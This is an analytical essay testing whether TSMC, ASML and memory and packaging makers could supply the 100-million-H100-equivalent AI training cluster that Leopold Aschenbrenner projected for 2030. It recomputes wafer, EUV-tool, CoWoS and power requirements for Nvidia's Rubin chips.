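# Could the chip industry supply Aschenbrenner's 100-million-GPU cluster by 2030?

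## What Aschenbrenner projected and what he said about chips

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected that by about 2030 the largest AI training cluster would have the computing power of 100 million H100s. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, and a training cluster is the set of chips that a company uses together for one training run, on one site or on several linked ones. The projection appears in Part IIIa of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. That part, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, makes rough estimates of how much money, electricity and silicon AI would need if its growth continued. Aschenbrenner called the factory-building that AI as a whole would require "intense, but doable".

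### The parts of an accelerator

An H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip package used to train or run AI models. Its core is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Nvidia designs the die, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it in a chip factory, or fab. Fabs print many dies at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, so the industry measures capacity in wafers per month. Labels such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm refer to generations of the manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC makes the H100's die on 5 nm production lines.

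Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic die. Each stack consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, piled up so that data reaches the logic die quickly. TSMC does not make memory, but SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States do, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on TSMC's possible entry into the memory business. TSMC joins the pieces with an advanced packaging method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which sets logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared wiring layer and mounts the assembly on a base. Intel and others also do advanced packaging. A shortage of logic dies, memory or packaging delays the finished accelerator, even if the other two are plentiful.

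Accelerators differ in computing power, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Aschenbrenner used the unit loosely. He took an H100 to be worth two or three of its predecessor, the A100, and counted the newer B100 as two H100s or a little more. The research group Epoch AI defines the unit more strictly in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of accelerator shipments. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI describes the unit as an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications, and real performance can differ.

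### Two tables, one for the cluster and one for the world

The cluster table starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 on about 25,000 A100s, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, according to outside estimates. Aschenbrenner then extended the trend of training compute growing by half an order of magnitude a year (a little over threefold), so the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years.

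| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW |
| ~2024 | ~100,000 | billions of dollars | ~100 MW |
| ~2026 | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW |
| ~2028 | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW |
| ~2030 | ~100 million | over $1 trillion | ~100 GW |

The power column uses 1 kW per H100e. An H100 draws 700 W alone and about 1,400 W with its share of cooling, networking and storage, so the 1 kW figure includes some gain in efficiency. Running a 100 GW cluster for a year would take 876 TWh, about a fifth of annual US electricity generation.

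The cost column depends on a bigger assumption, that computing power per dollar improves by 35% a year. Aschenbrenner put an H100 at about $25,000 and the rest of the cluster at about the same amount per GPU. At $50,000 per H100e, 100 million would cost $5 trillion. At 35% a year, the fivefold improvement needed to reach his $1 trillion figure takes a little over five years.

His other table covers all AI accelerators shipped worldwide each year. In it, he expected total investment to double annually, more slowly than the largest clusters grow.

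| Year | World AI investment | Accelerators shipped that year (H100e) | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge wafer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 4 times that output |

Together, the tables imply that the largest cluster's share of the world's annual chip shipments grows from 1–2% in 2024 to about 10% in 2028. It reaches a quarter in 2030 if the "many hundreds of millions" of chips shipped that year means 400 million. Aschenbrenner expected the share to rise because he thought the field might consolidate into a few leading labs.

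He labelled both tables as rough back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they are not quite consistent with each other. The world table implies about $20,000 of investment per H100e in 2028, and the same in 2030 assuming 400 million H100e. The cluster table implies about half that for its 2030 hardware. He also acknowledged that a trillion dollars might buy a cluster three times larger than the one in the table. These figures are too rough to answer a question where a factor of two matters.

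His forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, did not depend on the last row either. He thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough, which falls somewhere between his 2026 and 2028 rows. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than he expected. So his main forecast could still come true even if the chip industry failed to supply 100 million H100e.

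### The argument about chips

Aschenbrenner considered chips a smaller constraint than electricity. He wrote that a buyer might wait a year for GPUs, but that power, land, permits and construction take much longer. In a note, he argued that power would run short before fabs do because phones accounted for close to half of the demand for leading-edge chips, and phone chips sit idle most of the time. Using the same wafers for data-centre chips, which run near full power all day, raises electricity use enormously without requiring new fabs.

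The ranking has had a mixed reception. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long review of his forecasts, credits him with seeing the power constraint before it became the industry consensus, and points to waits of up to six years for large gas turbines. But TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has since said, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes him alongside an executive at the chip designer Broadcom who made a similar remark. Wei was partly repeating what cloud companies had told him. In an earnings call excerpted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he said they had started working on power five or six years earlier and now lacked silicon. These companies all have an interest in selling or buying chips, but the claim comes from both sellers and buyers, which suggests that chips had overtaken power as the tighter limit for at least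 some large buyers by 2026.

Aschenbrenner then argued that AI had plenty of room to grow within the existing chip industry. AI chips used less than 10% of TSMC's leading-edge production in 2024, so AI could take over wafers that then went to other products. He noted that all the accelerators from 2024, put in one place, would almost fill his 2028 cluster, and that about one year of TSMC's entire output could supply the logic dies for the trillion-dollar cluster. He added that TSMC would not give all its wafers to AI, and that AI companies would not put all their chips in one cluster.

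Packaging (CoWoS) and memory (HBM) had less existing capacity for AI to take over, because they serve AI much more exclusively than logic fabs do. Aschenbrenner named them as the main near-term limit on GPU output. He still judged them "comparatively 'easy' to scale", mostly because TSMC was already quickly building entirely new packaging plants, but that evidence concerns only packaging. His judgment looks optimistic for memory, given the shortages across several industries that Howell (2026) describes in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

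Aschenbrenner accepted that AI would eventually outgrow existing fabs. Hundreds of millions of GPUs a year would require dozens of new TSMC "Gigafabs", each costing around $20 billion and producing 100,000 wafers a month. Including memory, packaging and networking, the total cost could exceed $1 trillion. He thought this was feasible, but that the biggest obstacle might be TSMC not even trying, since the company expected AI to grow by "only" 50% a year. CNAS lists long lead times, high capital costs and a history of boom and bust as reasons for chipmakers to be cautious.

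### Checking the arithmetic

The inputs stand in a note to the essay. Aschenbrenner credited TSMC with a little over 150,000 wafers a month at 5 nm, a coming 100,000 at 3 nm and probably another 150,000 or so at 7 nm. He assumed roughly 35 H100s per wafer and did not derive that number. The cluster's needs follow directly:

- 100 million H100s ÷ 35 per wafer ≈ 2.9 million wafers.
- 5 nm and 3 nm together: 250,000 a month × 12 = 3 million wafers a year. The cluster takes 95% of it.
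- With 7 nm: 400,000 a month × 12 = 4.8 million wafers a year. The cluster takes 60%.

So "100% of TSMC's output for a year" is correct only if 7 nm wafers are excluded. Excluding them is the better choice here, because the H100 is a 5 nm chip and an older line could not produce it. His "less than 10%" holds either way, because 5–10 million H100s need about 140,000 to 290,000 wafers, which is 5–10% of the total without 7 nm and 3–6% of the total with it.

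Aschenbrenner's "dozens" of fabs overstates the number needed for logic chips alone. One fab at 100,000 wafers a month makes 1.2 million wafers a year, or 42 million H100s at 35 per wafer. Two and a half such fabs could fill the 100-million-GPU cluster in a year, and about ten could make 400 million H100s. Two dozen would make a billion a year, well beyond what most readers would understand by "hundreds of millions". His own table also supports a lower count, since four times the 2024 capacity is the output of 10 to 16 Gigafabs, depending on whether 7 nm counts. Ten fabs at his price cost $200 billion, which leaves most of the trillion dollars for memory, packaging and everything else.

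These estimates assume that each wafer yields 35 H100e through 2030. Designs that get more computing out of each wafer would reduce the number of wafers needed. Switching to bigger packages would not do so by itself, because they also use more silicon. Aschenbrenner described the B100, for example, as effectively two H100s "stapled together".

TSMC's capacity, estimated from revenue, had roughly doubled in five years, or grown 15% a year. That probably overstates the growth in wafer output, since revenue also rises with prices. Reaching four times the 2024 capacity by 2030 would take growth of 26% a year, and that is for AI alone, excluding phone chips and other products. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's estimate that TSMC would have to expand at least twice as fast as before.

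If shipments in H100e grew at the 50% a year that TSMC expected for AI, a rate Aschenbrenner considered too cautious, they would rise from 5–10 million in 2024 to 57–114 million in 2030. World output that year would be about enough for one of his clusters. To reach 400 million, shipments would have to grow by 85–110% a year for six years.

### Three mistakes in counting

H100e is a unit of computing power, so a cluster of 100 million H100e would need only about 43 million TPUv7s or around 50 million B100s. The relevant count depends on the production step. The newer chips roughly halve the number of packages to assemble, but fabs still have to make two large dies for every B100.

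Another mistake is to confuse a year's output with the total number of chips in service. Aschenbrenner's world table gives shipments per year. When shipments double annually, each year's output roughly equals that of all earlier years combined, so confusing the two figures causes an error of about a factor of two. Epoch AI publishes both sales by period and running totals, so anyone using its figures has to check which kind they are. A cluster's builder can collect chips over more than one year, but most of the older chips are already in use elsewhere.

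Finally, one cluster could not take the world's entire output of accelerators. Companies also need them for inference, the running of finished models for users, and Aschenbrenner expected inference to take a strong majority of GPUs. He gave the example of Meta, which had bought 350,000 H100s but used only about 45,000 of them, or 13%, in its largest training clusters. Rival labs want chips as well. To supply a 100-million-GPU cluster, the industry would therefore have to make several times 100 million H100e.

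### What he has said since

Aschenbrenner later founded a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, and returned to chip supply in a letter to its investors. The letter runs to more than 160 pages and is dated 24 November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. A stock analyst later posted it online. Press accounts show that his emphasis had shifted towards memory. *SK Hynix Called The Nvidia Of The Reinforcement Learning Era* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the argument that longer-running models and AI agents could make memory bandwidth a critical bottleneck.

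*前OpenAI研究员称SK海力士是"强化学习时代的英伟达"* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网 that relays South Korea's *Chosun Ilbo*, gives more of the reasoning. Agents process longer texts and generate more text themselves, so their need for memory may grow faster than their need for calculation. In some reinforcement learning tasks, where a model learns by trial and reward, the GPUs use less than 5% of their computing capacity. If that is right, a count in H100e is a poor measure of how much of such work a cluster can do, because the unit measures only peak calculation.

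The letter goes further than the essay, which described HBM as a bottleneck that would be comparatively easy to relieve. Aschenbrenner has also invested in line with this view. His fund began buying SK Hynix shares in November 2024, and they were at one time its largest holding.

Aschenbrenner now thinks AI may help design chips and build fabs from 2028, according to *爆仓的"AI股神"写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an account of his letter for Tencent's technology desk. A fab started with AI's help in 2028 would have about two years to open, reach full output and supply a 2030 cluster.

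## Whether fabs can supply enough logic wafers

Aschenbrenner based his wafer estimate on the H100, but a cluster built in 2030 will use newer chips. A better starting point is Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia is now bringing into full production. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centres, gave wafer figures for Rubin in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He estimated that one gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. That gigawatt is the power the servers draw, and the whole site needs 20–30% more for cooling and electrical losses.

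### From gigawatts to H100e

Nvidia gives a Rubin rack a maximum design power of 227 kW, and each rack holds 72 GPUs. Combined with the speeds in Nvidia's specifications, that gives:

- 227 kW ÷ 72 ≈ 3.15 kW per GPU, so 1 GW powers about 317,000 GPUs.
- A Rubin GPU performs 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 performs 1.98 quadrillion, so one Rubin is 8.8 H100e.
- 317,000 × 8.8 ≈ 2.8 million H100e per gigawatt.

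A comparison of Rubin with the H100 can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Specification sheets often list the H100 at 3.96 quadrillion operations per second, but that speed applies only "with sparsity", when the chip can skip zeros in the data, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* table notes. Dividing Rubin's speed without sparsity by that figure halves the ratio of their speeds, while comparing Rubin's 4-bit training speed with the H100's 8-bit speed doubles it.

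How many H100s a Rubin is worth also depends on the number format. At 16 bits, it is worth only about 4, and a gigawatt powers 1.3 million H100e. Nvidia has designed each recent generation for shorter numbers, so Rubin improves on the H100 much less in 16-bit work. Epoch AI defines the H100e at 8 bits, but a lab that trained entirely in 16-bit numbers would need more than twice as many Rubins to match the same number of H100s as it would at 8 bits.

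The number of GPUs a gigawatt can power is also uncertain. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allow 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs, or 230,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Nvidia advertises 40,000 per 100 MW, or 400,000 per gigawatt, but only with software that moves unused power between racks. It warns that training leaves less room for this than inference does. These figures give a range of 2.0–3.5 million H100e per gigawatt at 8 bits.

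Patel's wafer count, which works out at just under six GPUs per 3 nm wafer, fits the middle of that range. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that about 109,000 phone wafers could instead make some 700,000 Rubin GPUs, a little over six per wafer. Like Patel, they write for SemiAnalysis, so this is not independent confirmation.

SemiAnalysis's figure of six GPUs per wafer is surprisingly low. A Rubin GPU has two large logic dies, so at Aschenbrenner's figure of 35 large dies per wafer, one wafer would make about 17 GPUs. The CPUs and network switches in the same racks also use 3 nm wafers, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. If SemiAnalysis's figure is too low, the cluster needs fewer wafers than the table below shows.

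### What the cluster needs

The table uses 317,000 GPUs per gigawatt and adds 25% to the servers' power for the rest of the site.

| Target | Server power | Site power | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm wafers | DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million H100e at 8 bits | 36 GW | 45 GW | 2.0 million | 0.2 million | 6.1 million |
| 100 million H100e at 16 bits | 78 GW | 98 GW | 4.3 million | 0.5 million | 13 million |
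| 100 GW site | 80 GW | 100 GW | 4.4 million | 0.5 million | 14 million |

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 1 kW per H100e, including cooling and networking, is almost exactly right at 16 bits. At 8 bits, Rubin needs only 0.45 kW per H100e, so his two descriptions of the 2030 cluster, 100 GW and 100 million H100e, no longer match. A 100 GW site would hold about 220 million H100e and take more than twice as many wafers as a cluster of 100 million.

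The first row is the fairer test of a forecast stated in H100s. But in a note to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected that if efficiency improved more than he had forecast, the cluster would use the same power and do more computing. On that reading, the chip industry has to meet the demand in the last row.

Rubin's successors will get more computing from each wafer, though past gains suggest this will help only moderately. Aschenbrenner estimates that a wafer of H100 chips provides 35 H100 equivalents. A wafer of Rubin chips provides about 51 at 8-bit precision, but only 23 at 16-bit.

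### How 3 nm ran short

In 2024, AI companies could still grow by taking wafers from phones and PCs. By 2026, most of the main accelerator families were moving to 3 nm at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do the processors and network chips that go with them. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

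They also expect TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other fabs. TSMC cannot install more machines because it has no cleanroom (filtered-air space) left to put them in.

Their figures also give a minimum for TSMC's total 3 nm output in 2026. AI takes roughly 60% of the wafers, so the 437,000 that phones use are at most the other 40%, and TSMC must make at least 1.1 million. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, guessed 150,000 a month, or 1.8 million a year. At the 2026 rate, the 8-bit cluster would take all of TSMC's 3 nm output for between 13 and 22 months.

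Cutting phone production would not free enough wafers for the cluster. If every 3 nm phone wafer of 2026 went to Rubin systems instead, those systems would total about 8 GW, or 22 million H100e.

Apple and other phone-chip designers are shifting to 2 nm, so some of the capacity that AI could still take over has moved there. AMD already uses 2 nm for the main computing dies of its MI400. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 2 nm capacity is also short and that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that 2 nm would eventually reach about the same volume as 3 nm. If so, it would roughly double the pool of wafers, but AI companies would again have to outbid phone makers for the added capacity.

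### Is TSMC trying?

Aschenbrenner feared that TSMC might not attempt the expansion, which fits the years up to 2025 better than 2026. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. According to Patel, when Google asked for more wafers after demand for its TPUs jumped, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

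TSMC's plans are now much larger. 张's account of its October 2026 earnings call, *台积电法说会*, reports nearly 25 construction projects worldwide, including 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six more abroad. The company has added another 3 nm fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and brought forward its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027.

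TSMC was also investing $165 billion in its Arizona fabs in June, according to The News International's *AI demand is so high 'we can only produce so much'* (2026). In July, it raised its planned US investment by $100 billion, according to Chen's *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B* (2026).

C. C. Wei's statements have changed accordingly. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he told reporters in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, he said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others and was considering Texas as a further site. TSMC is even discussing using Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, provided it runs the plant. These are a seller's statements to customers and investors, but TSMC's spending supports them. It plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, about 50% more than the roughly $40 billion that Dwarkesh Patel gave for 2025.

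That is about three times as fast as before by revenue, the measure Aschenbrenner used. TSMC's dollar revenue is on course to grow 44% in 2026, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). It grew about 15% a year over the five years before Aschenbrenner's essay. Here too, revenue probably overstates the growth in wafer output.

Capital spending is a better guide to 2030 because new fabs take years to open. TSMC has not given a spending figure for 2027. Analysts expect $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion. Spending would rise by 20–45% under these forecasts.

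The share of 3 nm output that the cluster would need depends heavily on how fast that output grows. If it grew at the old rate of 15% a year from 2026, it would reach 1.9–3.1 million wafers in 2030, and the 8-bit cluster would take between three-fifths and all of them. At 30% a year, output would reach 3.1–5.1 million wafers, and the cluster's share would fall to roughly 40–60%. These figures exclude wafers at 2 nm and below, which would add to the supply. Even at the faster rate, the 16-bit cluster and the 100 GW site would need most of the 3 nm output, and perhaps more than the total.

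Little time is left to start new projects. Epoch AI's essay on lead times estimated about two years for a major upgrade of an existing fab and four to five for a new one, including permits and the time to reach full output. At that pace, a fab first planned at the end of 2026 would open too late for a 2030 cluster. Patel's estimate of two to three years for construction is more favourable, and TSMC's timetable in Tainan suggests it can build quickly on sites it already knows.

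### The limit set by EUV machines

Every advanced fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, the machines that print the finest layers of a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Patel expects their supply to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. His derivation goes like this:

1. A 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt need 1.1 million passes.
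2. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year.
4. 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools for each gigawatt made per year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.
5. With 700 tools in 2030, the industry could make chips for 200 GW a year if all of them served AI.

At 8 bits, 200 GW is about 560 million H100e. The 100-million cluster would occupy about 125 EUV tools for a year, or 18% of the total, and the 100 GW site would need about 280, or 40%. The supply of EUV tools therefore does not rule out either one, though the 100 GW site would leave little for everyone else.

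The estimate of 700 tools is slightly high. Patel starts from 250–300 existing tools and adds ASML's output, which he puts at about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Elsewhere in the interview he gives the current rate as 60. The total reaches 700 only if it includes tools shipped during 2030, which customers need many months to reassemble and test. Without those tools, the total is closer to 600, enough for about 170 GW.

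An error in the assumed throughput could change the limit more, and in the opposite direction. Patel deliberately ignored improvements in speed, although he said the tools' capabilities have more than doubled since the early models, especially in throughput. If the average tool in 2030 handled 110 wafers an hour instead of 75, the limit would rise to almost 300 GW. But some of the tools will still be making chips for phones and PCs, and chipmakers cannot quickly convert a memory fab to logic to correct an imbalance between the two.

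Money alone would not bring many more tools by 2030. The 3.5 tools needed to supply a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs around $50 billion, so AI companies could easily pay more for tools. But each tool contains about 18 precision mirrors, mainly from Carl Zeiss, and a light source that fires lasers at droplets of tin. Few people can build these parts, and ASML relies on more than ten thousand suppliers. Patel thinks many of these suppliers already consider growth from 60 to 100 tools a year ambitious. Aschenbrenner's worry that a company might not try to expand may now apply better to ASML and its suppliers than to TSMC. *TSMC's 20-Fab Buildout Fall Short as AI Chip Demand Doubles Equipment Orders* (2026), an AI-drafted digest of Taiwanese news from AsiaAI.FYI, reports that TSMC's estimate of its equipment needs nearly doubled within two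 quarters, a sign that orders are rising.

The same inputs suggest that Aschenbrenner's estimate of $20 billion for a fab making 100,000 wafers a month is too low. At 3 nm, such a fab would need about 40 EUV tools. At Patel's price of $300–400 million each, they would cost $12–16 billion, leaving only $4–8 billion for the building and all the other machines. Patel puts EUV at about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer. If EUV's share of the fab's cost is similar, the fab would cost $40 billion or more.

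TSMC's budget also suggests that $20 billion per fab is too low. At that price, its 2026 spending would pay for three such fabs, which together would have twice the 3 nm capacity that Dwarkesh Patel guessed for the whole company. At double the price, ten fabs would cost $400 billion instead of $200 billion, which is still within the trillion dollars that Aschenbrenner allowed for the whole chip build-out.

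### Chips or power

Patel argues that chips have again become a tighter limit than electricity. A fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre often takes less than one, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. There are also many ways to generate power, whereas EUV tools have no substitute. If the three makers of the most efficient gas turbines are sold out, a developer can buy ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These cost more, but AI companies can afford them. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

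Rubin is further evidence that newer chips have eased the power problem more than the wafer problem. Compared with the H100 at its actual 1.4 kW, Rubin needs about a third of the power per H100e at 8 bits, but about 70% of the wafers. At 16 bits, it needs less power but more wafers.

The best reply is that Patel is talking about the whole industry, while Aschenbrenner's forecast concerns one cluster. Chips can come from many fabs, but a cluster on a single site needs all its electricity in one place. Even the 8-bit cluster would need 45 GW. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre, at a little over 1.5 GW, in late 2029 or 2030. It also estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years, which is no faster than upgrading a fab. Labour is another difficulty, as Patel concedes. Dwarkesh Patel noted that a 1.2 GW site in Texas had about 5,000 workers, and at that ratio a 45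 GW site would need nearly 190,000.

This reply depends on whether a company can spread one training run over distant sites. Aschenbrenner noted that power would be much easier to find across 100 locations. If a company can split training this way, Patel's argument would apply to the cluster too, and wafers would be harder to get than power. If training has to stay in one place, a lack of power could still prevent a 100-million-H100e cluster, even in a year when the world made enough chips for several.

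Epoch AI's essay argued that investors would expand in steps, waiting to see returns before each one, and that growing lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Investors have since been bolder than this. SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together spend around $600 billion in 2026, although much of that goes to deposits and construction for later years.

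### Older fabs as a fallback

If EUV tools run short, chipmakers could make AI chips on 7 nm lines. Chinese manufacturers already do so with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and more plentiful type. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that TSMC's 7 nm lines might add 50–100 GW if such chips were about half as good per wafer.

The loss would probably be much larger. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third of an H100 and less than a tenth of a Rubin. If TSMC used all of the 150,000 wafers a month that Aschenbrenner attributed to 7 nm for AI chips, at 35 A100s per wafer, a year's output would equal about 20 million H100e, or a fifth of the cluster. A new design could do better, because some of Nvidia's later improvements would also work at 7 nm.

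But Patel argues that raw speed understates the gap, because large models run on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, uses the same class of manufacturing process as the H100 generation and is only two to three times as fast on paper. Yet Patel puts its advantage at about twentyfold when it serves some large models at high speed. A cluster of weaker 7 nm chips would have to send more data between chips and would use more electricity for the same work. Its logic dies could be made without EUV, but the memory beside them would still need it. Patel thinks companies might accept these drawbacks if computing became valuable enough, but he considers it unlikely.

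## Whether packaging and high-bandwidth memory can keep up

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers, according to Epoch AI's study of chip components. Aschenbrenner argued that AI could take over logic wafers from other products. But AI already used nearly all the packaging capacity and HBM, so further growth needed new production lines or, for HBM, wafers taken from ordinary DRAM.

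### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Chip designers do not publish how many components they use, so Epoch AI worked backwards from sales:

1. It estimated how many accelerators each company sold per quarter, mostly from revenue and average prices. It added unsold stock, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025, because those chips had used components too.
2. It moved production back in time. In Epoch AI's full methodology, TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before a chip's sale, and packaging begins about eight weeks before.
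3. It turned chips into components. For packaging, the formula is wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield). For HBM, it multiplied each chip's memory by a price per gigabyte.
4. It divided the result by estimated world supply, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The published figure is the median.

The full methodology gives slightly different shares of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic, but the gap between logic and the other two is far too large for these differences to matter. A bigger weakness is that the simulation cannot correct errors in its starting ranges. The CoWoS supply figures, for example, are straight-line interpolations between analysts' year-end estimates. The study also leaves out designers such as Huawei, Meta and Microsoft, and probably understates Google and Amazon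 because it lacks data on their stocks of parts.

A high share does not by itself prove a shortage, since HBM would go mostly to AI chips even in a glut. The quarterly figures are better evidence, and they show that the tightest component changed from packaging to memory within a year. The four companies used 99% of CoWoS capacity in early 2025 but only 84% by the end of the year, after TSMC had expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, against 80 GB in the H100, so memory demand rose much faster than the number of chips.

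### How many accelerators CoWoS can package

TSMC builds CoWoS packages side by side on 300 mm wafers, then cuts them apart. The industry measures the interposer, the wiring layer under the dies, in reticles. One reticle is 26 × 33 mm, the size of the largest die a lithography machine can print.

Larger interposers mean fewer packages per wafer, and they waste more space at the wafer's round edge. With a 3 mm margin, a wafer fits about 17 square interposers of 3.3 reticles each, but only about 10 of 5.5 reticles, the size TSMC (2026) says it is now producing. Only three fit at 14 reticles, the size planned for 2028.

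The number of packages is therefore a poor guide to computing power. TSMC's 14-reticle package will hold about ten large compute dies, so a wafer with three of these packages would carry about 30 dies, while ten packages with two dies each, as in Rubin, carry 20.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' estimates |
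| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| End of 2026 | ~130,000 | Supply-chain reports |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Reported target |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported target |

TSMC publishes none of these figures. Epoch AI collected the first three from industry analysts. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Taiwanese trade report, says that equipment makers had expected 110,000 for the end of 2026 before the figure rose above 130,000. Atkinson's *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000.

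The later targets are less certain. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the 2027 figure to "market chatter". The 2028 target comes from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), an AI-drafted summary of Taiwanese news, though optimists in the Eastmoney report expect 240,000–260,000 one year earlier. According to Focus Taiwan, a TSMC executive gave a growth rate that fits these targets, more than 80% a year through 2027 for CoWoS and a related stacking method. At 80% a year, the 70,000 at the end of 2025 would become 126,000 at the end of 2026 and 227,000 at the end of 2027.

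To convert capacity into computing power, suppose that every package is a Rubin on a 5.5-reticle interposer. That is probably larger than a Rubin needs, so the result is cautious. Yields at this size consistently exceed 98%, according to TrendForce. A full year at the end-2026 rate then gives:

- 130,000 × 12 = 1.56 million wafers.
- 1.56 million × 10 packages × 98% ≈ 15 million Rubins.
- 15 million × 8.8 ≈ 135 million H100e at 8 bits, or a little over 60 million at 16 bits.

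At 260,000 packaging wafers a month, the yearly totals double to about 270 million H100e at 8 bits and 125 million at 16 bits. The 100-million-H100e cluster would need 1.2 million wafers at 8 bits, or 37% of a year's capacity, and about 80% at 16 bits. A 100 GW site would also need about 80%.

By this arithmetic, logic wafers should run out before packaging does. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 1.3 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, and Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the current rate was 1.8 million a year. If AI gets 60% of the wafers and each yields six Rubin GPUs, that is enough for only 5 to 6.5 million GPUs a year.

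CoWoS was still in short supply in 2026, however. Wei called it "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, and Chen found it still short in September. This is partly because older 5 nm accelerators also need packaging, and because TSMC reaches the 130,000 rate only at the end of the year.

### Why packaging is easier to expand

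Aschenbrenner's phrase "comparatively 'easy' to scale" holds up well for CoWoS. If the 2026 reports are right, capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's account of the July reports, whereas a new logic fab takes years. TSMC had not yet divided its 2027 equipment orders among suppliers at that point, so some feared they could not deliver in time. A delay of a few months in 2027 would matter little to a cluster due in 2030.

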